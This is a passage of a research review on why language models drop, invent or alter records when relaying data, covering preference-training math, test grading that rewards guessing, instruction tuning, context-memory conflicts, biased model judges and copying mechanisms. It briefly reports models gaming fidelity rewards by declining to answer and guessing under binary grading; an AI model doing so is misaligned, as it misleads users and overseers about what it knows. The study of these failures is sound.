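A study from October 2026 used ToTTo to compare two ways of generating text. An *autoregressive* model, like most language models, writes one token at a time from left to right. A *diffusion language model* starts with a sequence of masked tokens and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides.

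Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested two autoregressive models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and two diffusion models, MDLM and LLaDA. Each model described 500 tables, with between zero and ten worked examples in the prompt. The researchers used BLEU to measure similarity to the reference sentence, and an entailment classifier to estimate how well the table supported the output. For LLaDA, the two measures moved in opposite directions:

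| Worked examples in the prompt | BLEU | Mean entailment probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 |

Merimi and colleagues also trained LLaDA further on 5,000 ToTTo examples. With one worked example in the prompt, this version reached the highest BLEU in the study, 24.2, but its mean entailment probability was only 0.36. In a manual check of 30 outputs per model, 47% of the original LLaDA's outputs were faithful, compared with 27% of the further-trained version's.

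This looks like direct evidence that imitating reference texts makes a model less faithful, but part of the effect comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They kept only the highlighted cells, which left out the title of the Wikipedia page, and Parikh and colleagues had found that 82 of 100 sampled sentences relied on that title. For example, one input gives the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn. The reference sentence names the actress, Alma Jodorowsky, who is not in the input. LLaDA named Maisie Williams instead, and the version with further training named Colin Hanks.

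The worked examples probably included similar sentences, which would have shown the model that a good description names an actor. The experiment therefore illustrates how mismatched examples can lead a model to supply details missing from the table, but its rates would not apply to tables that contain everything the reference sentence mentions.

The study provides much less evidence about the training objective, because size or instruction tuning could explain why LLaDA did better than the autoregressive models. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and had already been instruction-tuned, while GPT-Neo has 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-2 has 117 million. The other diffusion model, MDLM, has 0.6 billion, and its entailment score was lower than GPT-2's at every number of worked examples.

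Even a comparison of equally large models would not settle whether training favours plausible text over faithful copying, because both kinds learn by predicting hidden tokens in existing text. They differ in which tokens they predict and in what order. Merimi and colleagues also did not measure omissions.

### How a small preference grows during training

Training on human preferences could turn a slight dislike of untidy lists into a strong habit. Suppose raters compare two answers to the heat pump request. The complete list includes the line with "[title unavailable]", and the tidy list leaves that result out. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer the tidy list. (This number is invented.)

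The reward model gives each answer a score, r. It normally learns these scores through the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(tidy preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_tidy − r_complete))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. For the formula to give 0.6, the gap has to be

r_tidy − r_complete = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, but with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

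R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the answers varied and close to the kind that the reward model was trained to score.

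The policy (the model's probabilities over answers) that maximises the average of R has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one answer's probability is divided by the other's:

π*(tidy) / π*(complete) = [π₀(tidy) / π₀(complete)] × e^((r_tidy − r_complete)/β)

With β = 0.1, the last factor is e^(10 × ln 1.5) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model was equally likely to write either list, the trained model would write the tidy one 98% of the time. If the starting model wrote the tidy list only 10% of the time, the trained model would write it about 87% of the time. The next table shows the effect of other preferences, with β = 0.1 and even starting odds.

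| Raters who prefer the tidy list | Factor applied to the odds | Tidy lists after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.017 | 2% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 52% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 60% | 58 | 98% |

If 60% of raters instead preferred the complete list, the same training would nearly eliminate the tidy one. The effect also depends on the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a 60% preference for the tidy list gives a factor of only 1.5, and the trained model would write that list 60% of the time.

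Unlike this example, real training usually stops before it reaches the best possible policy and involves far more than two possible answers. The reward model also has to generalise from comparisons of answers to other prompts, so its scores for these two lists might not match raters' judgements of them. The example shows that a modest preference is enough to produce a strong habit, but not that raters have this preference.

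### What raters have preferred in practice

Some rating instructions would favour the tidy list. Dhingra and colleagues told crowd workers comparing descriptions of tables that more facts are "not always better if it hurts the naturalness". A rater could reasonably follow that advice and mark down a line that reads "[title unavailable]". Ratings also depend on what raters can see. In the E2E challenge, Sheff2 ranked well only with judges who had not seen the data.

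The clearest evidence against the claim that this training favours plausibility over faithful copying comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who used human preferences to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters scored the summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post's important information. Models trained on preferences beat models that had only imitated human summaries on all three measures, and improved most in coverage. Training on preferences also led the models to write longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage.

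However, the summaries were limited to 48 tokens and coverage counted only important information, so a rater could give full marks to a summary that left out most details of the post. Stiennon and colleagues also carefully trained and monitored their raters, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Less careful raters might not notice a missing record.

An earlier experiment showed that preference training can even encourage copying. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes its summarisation models as "smart copiers". Stiennon and colleagues report that the raters in that project liked summaries made of extracts from the source, but often disagreed with the researchers about quality. A model that copies a few good sentences is still choosing what to leave out, so this result doesn't show that it would copy every record in a list.

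None of these studies asked raters to choose between a complete list and a tidier, incomplete one. If raters did prefer the tidier list, developers could still reward fidelity directly. However, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models can satisfy such rewards through shortcuts such as declining to answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose and tune models by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests use *binary grading*, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that under this rule, declining to answer is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. They examined ten popular tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one, WildBench, could give partial credit.

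Suppose a test asks for the title of result 3, and a model has a guess with a 2% chance of being right. Under binary grading, the guess has an expected score of 0.02, and "the title is unavailable" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the guess is right, its expected score is

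p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and the 2% guess has an expected score of −0.96.

Kalai and colleagues note that when a model has a search tool, binary grading still rewards guessing whenever the search fails to return a confident answer. A model that encounters a placeholder is in a similar position.

Other research has found the behaviour that this argument predicts. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) compares models' answers to the same question with sufficient and insufficient context. The models tended to answer even when they should have declined, and this was closely associated with their use of knowledge from training. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, asked to summarise an article that was not in the prompt, summarised an invented one. Neither study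 changed how a model was trained or graded, so they don't show that the tests caused the guessing, and Kalai and colleagues offer an argument about incentives rather than an experiment.

Their argument also explains why models fill gaps better than it explains why they drop records. Binary grading gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, so it should push a model to invent a title for result 3 rather than skip the result. Raters who like tidy lists would push it to skip the result. A test that counts omissions and fabrications separately could help distinguish these two pressures.

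In a relaying task, the correct output is the placeholder itself, so a fair test with binary grading would reward copying it. The argument would apply only if a model carried a guessing habit learned in question answering into a task that doesn't require guessing.

### Models before and after instruction tuning

Comparing a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, with its instruction-tuned version should show what the later training changes. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the question. They first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied text, then trained it further on general instructions. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on tasks where it wrote answers or summaries in its own words.

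The prompts told the model not to add information, so the fall in faithfulness was not due to an unclear request. Answers also became longer, which gives more room for error, but faithfulness fell substantially even among short answers. The drop was relatively small on tasks that required the model to extract a phrase from the text, which are closer to copying.

The type of training data may explain much of this. Wu and colleagues removed examples with supplied text from the instruction data, so the model may have become less faithful because it was no longer trained on such tasks. Conversely, when they trained an instruction-tuned model on tasks with supplied text, its faithfulness improved but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Like groundedness, their faithfulness score does not count omissions.

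Tests of copying give mixed results. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examined small models that solve arithmetic problems in writing and then copy a number from their working into the final answer. The base models already did this, and instruction tuning strengthened the effect, raising the measure of copying from 0.34 to 0.54 in one Gemma model. Tuning seems to reduce copying from memory, however. *ParaPO* (2025) found that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score for word-for-word reproduction of book passages from 16.0 to 1.8. This drop may be desirable for copyright reasons, and it doesn't imply that the model became worse at copying from its prompt.

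Tuning can also affect whether a model relies on the prompt or on its training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally followed prompt statements that contradicted their training at least as often as tuned models. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with the prompt 18.1% more.

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared complete lists, but the models had to produce them from memory. Some questions asked for every winner of an award, which can mean hundreds of names. On these questions, the base version of Gemma 3 27B had an F1 score of 0.338 and the tuned version 0.271. The base version also did better on the other five types of question, such as the area of a lake or the countries that border another country.

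Khalil and Mourad checked whether the chat format was responsible by giving both versions the same unfinished sentences to complete. On questions about area, the base version got 88% right and the tuned version 58%. Over several attempts, the base version gave the correct area at least once for 95% of the questions, but the tuned version did so for only 69%. In the previous generation, Gemma 2 27B, the gap in accuracy was only 8 percentage points. The loss therefore varies with how developers tune a model.

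These experiments measured support, memory or agreement with the prompt, but none counted records missing from a supplied list. Even a clear difference on such a test would be hard to attribute to fluency. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, notes that comparing base and tuned models combines the effects of instruction tuning, RLHF, safety filtering and output-format training. Meta, which developed those models, does not release the intermediate versions needed to separate these effects.

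Base models also don't reliably produce JSON or follow a chat format, so a researcher could mistake a formatting failure for a copying failure. Khalil and Mourad's method would avoid some of this problem. A researcher could show both versions a few short lists, each followed by an exact copy, and then a new list to copy. If a developer provided a version of the model from each stage of training, the researcher could use the same prompt to find the stage, if any, at which records began to disappear.

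## Do models change data that they find implausible?

If training leads models to prefer plausible text to faithful copying, they should be least faithful to data that they find implausible. Suppose the search engine in the heat pump example dates the field trial to 1824 instead of 2024. A faithful list would give the date as 1824, perhaps with a note that it looks wrong. A model that prefers plausible text might write 2024 or leave the date out.

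A model's *parametric knowledge* is what its weights store from training. A *context-memory conflict* arises when the prompt contradicts that knowledge. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, created such conflicts for 31 models. One of their prompts states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model follows the context if

P(London | prompt) > P(Warsaw | prompt)

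and falls back on stored knowledge if Warsaw is more probable. Over six kinds of fact, the models gave the stored answer 24% of the time on average. Larger models did so more often, partly because many of the smaller ones had never learned the fact.

The wording of the question could matter more than the choice of model. For Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the share of answers that came from memory rather than the context by 95 percentage points. The later stages of training had no consistent effect. They raised this share by 21 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models and lowered it by 13 in the Qwen3 models. Models therefore have no fixed preference for memory or context, and a finding from one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

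### Writing out true, false and fictional facts

The closest test to relaying is *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, which Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues published in September 2026. Each input was a set of one to nine facts in the form subject, predicate, object. The researchers built the sets from questions about local Czech and Slovak topics, which models are less likely to have memorised, and made three versions:

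- *Factual* sets are true.
- *Counterfactual* sets swap in other real names, dates and values of the same type, so a seventeenth-century battle might get a modern date.
- *Fictional* sets use invented people, places and works.

Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, turned each of the 2,847 sets into a sentence or two. They wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored the outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 5, deducting points for both omissions and unsupported claims. The table shows the average scores for the sets that had all three versions.

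| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Before rounding, the penalty was 0.049 points for counterfactual input and 0.030 for fictional input. The confidence intervals exclude zero, but both effects are tiny. A drop of 0.049 would result if about one output in 80 fell from 5 to 1 and the rest stayed the same. The output language mattered far more. Scores averaged 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian, which the small models could barely write.

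A false statement can only conflict with what a model has stored if the model has stored something relevant, so Kochelka and colleagues also asked each model to label the sets as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, was right 54% of the time, and the small models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Many of the false sets may therefore not have conflicted with anything the models had stored.

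Grouping the outputs by the model's own label addresses the question more directly. The large models scored 4.94 on sets they labelled factual and 4.92 on those they labelled counterfactual. The medium models did slightly better on the sets they labelled counterfactual (4.80 against 4.72), but the small models did clearly worse (3.44 against 3.88). One small model, Gemma 4 E2B, was an exception, scoring 4.54 on sets it labelled counterfactual and 4.09 on those it labelled factual. The comparison by label is weaker than the one in the table, because the groups contain different facts and different mixes of models.

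If models were deliberately correcting the data, a clear instruction not to should have raised their scores. In a second run, the prompt warned that some inputs would contradict common knowledge, and told the models to treat every fact as authoritative and not to correct it, hedge or refuse. The average score fell by 0.012, and nearly half of the outputs were identical to those from the first run. The new wording may have added little, since the original prompt already required models to preserve every value exactly.

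### When a model puts the true date back

A few outputs did fit the plausibility account. When a counterfactual input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. When another input gave 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, the same model rejected the date because it was before Kryl's birth. Tiny Aya, a small model, ignored an input that gave Austria's short name as "PIENAP" and wrote that Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe.

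In each case, a reader without the input would find the output more convincing than a faithful one. But the low average penalty implies that such corrections were rare. The extra instruction did not make Llama 4 Scout more faithful either. Its score fell by 0.188, the largest drop of any model, but the researchers attribute the biggest changes in the experiment to formatting in Upper Sorbian.

Kimi K3 also sorted the errors by type. The table shows the share of outputs with unsupported information and the share with missing facts, grouped by how the model had labelled the input.

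| Models and error | Labelled factual | Labelled fictional | Labelled counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unsupported information | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Large, missing facts | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Small, unsupported information | 3.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Small, missing facts | 9.7% | 7.1% | 8.1% |

The small models added more unsupported information when they labelled the input false or fictional, but they did not omit more facts. The large models rarely made either error. These rates are less certain than the overall scores because, outside Upper Sorbian, Kimi K3 reported three to four times as many omissions as a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did on the same outputs.

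### Missing facts in an older experiment

An earlier study, *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2023), did find more omissions when the model had no relevant knowledge. Axelsson and Skantze gave GPT-3.5 seventy sets of seven facts, with each set centred on a person. They made the same three versions of each set and checked whether the text stated, omitted or contradicted each fact.

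| Input | Stated | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 |

The total number of errors hardly changed, at 19, 20 and 22 out of 490 facts, but the types of error did. GPT-3.5's most common error on fictional data was leaving information out, while on factual data it contradicted the input more often than it omitted anything. This may be because GPT-3.5 had learned related facts about real people that it could write in place of the input, but had nothing to substitute for an invented fact.

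The counts are small, and only the differences between factual and fictional data were statistically significant. Crowd workers barely agreed on which facts were present, so Axelsson and Skantze did the labelling themselves. GPT-3.5 is also much weaker than current models. Still, a single faithfulness score would have been almost the same for all three kinds of data, so it would have hidden the change.

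### How the choice of judge changed the result

Kochelka and colleagues nearly reached a different conclusion. They wrote and refined the scoring instructions using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, and compared its scores with their own ratings of 540 outputs. They then rated another 108 outputs, which they had kept out of this process, and tested five judge setups on both samples. Their measure of agreement was *quadratic-weighted kappa*:

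κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement) / (squared disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring makes a gap of four points count 16 times as much as a gap of one.

| Judge | κ, first 540 outputs | κ, held-out 108 outputs | Same score as people, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
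| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with people but cost too much to run on more than 100,000 outputs, so the researchers used Kimi K3. DeepSeek's agreement with people fell sharply on the held-out outputs, which suggests that the scoring instructions were too closely tailored to its behaviour on the first sample.

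On the same texts, DeepSeek's scores gave a counterfactual penalty of 0.177, between three and four times Kimi's figure. If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the study would have reported clear evidence of a context-memory conflict. DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human ratings for 81% of the first sample, so a quick check of overall agreement might not have raised concern. But its errors depended on whether the input was true, which was the variable the experiment was testing.

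Kimi K3 was also biased. Its scores exceeded the human ratings by 0.35 points for factual input but only 0.16 for counterfactual input. That difference of 0.19 is nearly four times the penalty for counterfactual input in its scores. The human-rated sample contained more difficult outputs than the full dataset, so the bias can't simply be subtracted, but it could account for the whole penalty.

A model that judges faithfulness can also penalise faithful text because it treats the source as wrong. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o marked an answer that repeated this advice as incorrect because the advice was dangerous and contradicted the right answer. GPT-4o was supposed to judge faithfulness to the passage, and the answer was faithful. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.79 on a scale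 related to kappa, compared with 0.90 between the people.

### Larger effects in question answering

Conflicts have had much larger effects on question answering. For one part of *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had a model write a passage supporting a wrong answer to each of about 1,000 school science questions. One passage describes wood as magnetic, and the question is why a tree branch floats. The options include the answer the passage supports, that wood is magnetic, and the true answer, that wood is buoyant. Models were instructed to use only the passage.

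Without a passage, GPT-4o gave the true answer to 96.3% of the questions. With the false passages, it gave the answer that the passage supported to only 47.5%. People gave the supported answer to 95% of a sample, so the passages were clear enough. Larger models were not always more faithful. All 18 models date from September 2024 or earlier. The prompt contained both the supported answer and the true one, and the model had to choose between them, whereas in the triple experiment the true value appeared only if the model supplied it.

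How implausible a value is also affects whether models accept it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) changed values in retrieved documents by varying amounts. In one example, the original document gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 30 mg, while GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. The model answered 45 mg when the document's value was changed to 45 mg, but 20 mg when it was changed to 300 mg. Across the study's 1,294 questions, models were less likely to accept a value the further it was from the answer they gave without the document. They were more likely to accept it when they had been less confident in that answer.

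However, the models accepted many false values. When their own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. *ClashEval* counts overriding a false document as a success, but a test of whether models relay data faithfully would count it as an error.

Agents have also accepted bad data in tests. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that agents adopted corrupted results from a search tool 68.0% of the time on average, and from each of two other tools more than a third of the time. These rates should be much lower if models strongly preferred their stored knowledge in every task.

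### Substituted values in the PRGB benchmark

*PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also changes facts in documents, but does so to stop models from answering from memory. PRGB stands for Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark. Software fills each placeholder with a substitute value before the model sees the document, so the benchmark does not test how models treat empty fields or markers for missing content such as "[title unavailable]".

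In the main tests, Tan and colleagues ran each question with three different values in the slot and averaged the three scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.9% on the English questions and GPT-4o scored 70.9%. The Qwen2.5 models answered around 30% of the questions correctly for some values and incorrectly for others. Implausible values could have caused some of these errors, but they did not compare the values by plausibility.

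Other errors in the benchmark were plausible but incomplete answers that had nothing to do with disbelief. GPT-4 models sometimes shortened a full date to the month and year, although the document gave the day. Smaller models sometimes did better at finding a single fact because they copied the text word for word, while larger ones paraphrased it. When two documents described eucalyptus leaves as lanceolate and oval, GPT-4o mentioned only the first shape.

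### Why the results differ

The task explains much of the difference. Sun and colleagues gave six models the same contradictions in several tasks. In one, the model had to find the sentence in the passage that answered a question and copy it. Contradictions had little effect, and some models did slightly better when the passage was far-fetched. In another task, the model had to explain its answer and then choose one of four options, using only the passage. All six models did worse when the passage contradicted their stored knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on far-fetched passages than on passages that agreed with its knowledge.

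Copying requires the model to find the right words and repeat them. Answering a question also requires it to interpret the passage and choose between candidate answers, which gives stored knowledge more chances to affect the result. Turning triples into sentences lies between the two, because the model rephrases the relation but can copy the names and values. Relaying records in a table or as JSON should be closer still to copying, so the small penalty in Kochelka and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to relaying than the 47.5% in *FaithEval*.

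Model size has two opposing effects. Larger models have more stored knowledge, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that they relied on it more when a short prompt left them free to choose. With explicit instructions to express every fact, though, larger models were generally more faithful. gpt-oss-120b was the best model at detecting false input and also had the highest faithfulness score in the triple experiment, at 4.96, so recognising that a statement is false evidently does not prevent a model from repeating it.

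Models sometimes change unlikely values even when asked to copy them. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak et al., 2026) tested models on transcribing images of text containing deliberately misspelled words. The images were fully legible, but many models turned a word like "prbolem" into "problem". In tests with scrambled English words, the rewrite rate was 58.6% for olmOCR-2-7B, 27.4% for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. It was also zero for two traditional text-recognition programs, which make almost no use of how likely a word is.

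This is the clearest example of a model replacing what is on the page with something more plausible. But the models had to read text from images, whereas records in a prompt are already text. Gemini 3 Flash's result shows that a model trained on ordinary language can avoid the error.

### Implausible values and empty ones

The evidence suggests that models do not routinely replace data they find implausible. Large models passed on false facts almost as faithfully as true ones, and the small difference could come from the judge. Some models do seem to restore a familiar value occasionally, and more often when they have to choose an answer or read unclear spellings from an image. These tests used short inputs, so they don't show whether a model would be more likely to replace an implausible value in a list of 100 records, where copying is already less reliable.

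The results also don't show how models handle placeholders. An implausible value can conflict with one stored in the model's weights, as 2013 did with 1620. The title of result 3 is probably not in the weights, so "[title unavailable]" has no specific stored title to conflict with. The placeholder also isn't a false statement about the world. A model could therefore copy an impossible date correctly but skip a record with no title, or change the date but keep the record.

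Fictional facts are a little closer to placeholders, because in both cases the model has no stored value to restore. On such facts, GPT-3.5 omitted more, but the newer small models mainly invented more. *FaithEval* also includes a test that is closer to an empty field, in which Ming and colleagues removed the answer from passages and told models to reply "unknown" if the information was missing. GPT-4o did so 59.7% of the time and Phi-3-medium only 7.4%, although Phi-3-medium had answered 75.8% of the questions correctly from the original passages. How well a model uses a value that is present is therefore a poor guide to how it handles one that is absent. But these models had to notice a gap and report it, whereas a model relaying data only has to copy a marker already there.

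The test with matched lists could directly compare the effects of implausible values and placeholders if it included a fourth version of the target record, with a real title but an impossible date. If models altered the date but kept records with placeholders, stored knowledge would be the more likely cause of the change. Implausibility could not explain why models dropped the placeholder records if they copied the impossible date.

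## Why does exact copying fail even when the instruction is clear?

Language models make errors even when asked only to repeat a string of zeros and ones exactly, where no version is more plausible than another. Some errors in copying records must therefore come from the copying itself rather than from how models interpret the records. Repeated text can make a model lose track of its position in the source, a long output gives it more chances to make an error, and at some points a wrong token is almost as probable as the right one.

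### How a transformer copies text

A transformer has no copy command. It repeats text through attention, and much of the work seems to fall to pairs of components called *attention heads*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the pattern as

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

If B came after A earlier in the text, the model predicts B after the next A. Attention heads called *induction heads* produce this pattern.

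Suppose a model is copying the title "Installer survey, northern counties" and has just written "northern". If each word is one token, the next step works like this:

1. As the model processes the input, a head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each position. The position of "counties" now carries the information that "northern" came just before it.
2. A head in a later layer gives most of its weight to positions whose previous token matches the word the model has just written. Here that is the position of "counties".
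3. The later head raises the probability of "counties" as the next token.

The model then writes "counties" and matches that word in turn. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that induction needs two layers because "counties" in the input and "northern" in the answer share no information until the first head supplies it. Induction works for any pair of tokens, so a model can copy an identifier it has never seen.

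Experiments on small models support this account. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads of models that were learning to predict artificial sequences from their prompts. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

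The evidence is weaker for large models, where Olsson and colleagues' case is mostly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers. Induction is therefore a reasonable but incomplete first account of copying in current models.

### When two rows end the same way

Induction works well if the text that the model has just written occurs only once in the input. Lists with missing values can break this condition. In this invented list, two records have no date and no score:

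| Title | Date | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Installer survey | N/A | N/A |
| Noise limits | 2022-06-30 | 0.77 |
| Garden heating | N/A | N/A |
| Grant rules | 2024-09-02 | 0.64 |

Suppose the model has just copied the installer survey, so its answer ends in "N/A, N/A" and a line break. Those tokens occur twice in the input, followed by "Noise limits" the first time and "Grant rules" the second. If the model matches only those tokens, it has no basis for choosing between the two titles.

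If the model writes "Grant rules", it skips two records. From then on, each new token has a single match, so the copying continues to the end. The answer has an item recall of 0.5, but its item precision and groundedness are both 1.0, and nothing in it looks wrong. The model could also make the opposite error. After copying the garden heating record, it could match the first occurrence and write the noise limits record again.

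One of the skipped records, "Noise limits", has no missing values. If models make this kind of error, placeholders could cause them to skip complete records that come later, and a test that tracked only the records with placeholders would undercount the skipped records.

A longer match would prevent the error, because "Installer survey, N/A, N/A" occurs only once. Numbering the rows should also help, since the model could predict row 2 after row 1. The example therefore shows how a row could go missing but doesn't show how often this happens. The link to placeholders is inferred from experiments on other kinds of repeated text.

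### Strings with repeated parts

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models in June 2026 using material with many repeats: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. They built some nested strings from only two symbols by writing a string twice with a random symbol in between, then repeating the process. For example, 0 could become 010 and then 0100010. These strings had 128 to 4,095 symbols.

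In another task, closer to relaying records, the models received 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements and had to return them as a Python list, which meant adding little more than a pair of brackets. The measurements came from simulated signals, such as the swing of a pendulum, that repeated every 2 to 10 values.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, although every input fitted easily into their context windows. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. A copy counted as correct only if every symbol or number matched.

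To separate repetition from length, Wen and colleagues fixed the length at 1,000 symbols. They repeated a short block of m symbols to fill the string, then changed each symbol with probability p. A block survives unchanged with probability

(1 − p)^m

If each symbol is changed independently with probability p, a block of 10 symbols survives intact with probability 0.82 when p is 0.02 and 0.35 when p is 0.10. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately as more blocks survived. Random changes make each part of the string easier to tell from the others, although strings with more changes would seem harder for a person to copy.

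Most of the models had extended reasoning off or set to low. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.1's ability to write out a filtered list, so it might help here too.

### Copying by position

A model could avoid ambiguous matches by copying by position instead, taking the tenth token of the copy from the tenth token of the source. Wen and colleagues call this the *position-based* method and matching the *context-based* one. They conjecture that current models use a mixture of the two.

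The reason, they argue, lies in *positional encoding*, which gives a transformer information about the order of its tokens. Most leading models use *RoPE* (rotary position embedding), which represents how far apart two tokens are. This makes it easy to fetch a token from a fixed distance, such as three positions back. But if the source has n tokens and b tokens separate it from the copy, the distance from each source token to its copy is

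n + b

The distance between an item and its copy changes with the length of the source, so a model can't learn one distance that works for every list. Matching nearby text is an easier rule to learn, and it works on most text.

Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with this type of encoding can copy every two-symbol string of up to five symbols. A two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy much longer strings, so the design of larger models does not rule out position-based copying. The problem seems to be what models learn in training. Wen and colleagues trained small models on random strings. These models copied other random strings perfectly but did poorly when one symbol was much more common than the other, as models that relied on matching would.

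When a small model failed to copy a string of 100 symbols, a length it had seen in training, its last layer attended to the correct source positions but also, at regular intervals, to wrong positions nearby. These results come from models built for the experiment. Nobody outside the companies that make GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can inspect those models in this way, so the evidence for why they fail is indirect.

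### Positions in two dimensions

Wen and colleagues' remedy, *2D-RoPE*, gives each token a row number and a column number. Every line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. If the source is on one line and the copy on another, each copied token has the same column number as its source token or differs from it by a fixed amount. The model can then find the right token at a constant distance, regardless of the string's length.

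They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in their positional encoding, then trained both further on copying strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table shows the share of strings that the 1.4-billion-parameter versions copied exactly. Neither model had seen strings like the nested ones in this further training.

| Strings and encoding | 1,000 symbols | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
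| One symbol more common, RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| One symbol more common, 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| Nested repeats, RoPE | 21.6% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Nested repeats, 2D-RoPE | 100% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

Both models were trained to copy, using the same data, so the difference in the table comes from the encoding. The new encoding did not make the model worse at other tasks. Its average score on common-sense reasoning tests was 46.8, compared with 45.9 for RoPE.

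The benefit for lists of records is less certain, because the strings in these tests were on a single line. If every record has its own line, the distance in rows between a record and its copy depends on the number of records, so the original problem returns, this time with rows. Wen and colleagues also describe a version that learns its own coordinates, which might work better, but they tested it only on small models. To use either version, developers would have to train a model with the new encoding.

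### Knowing when to stop

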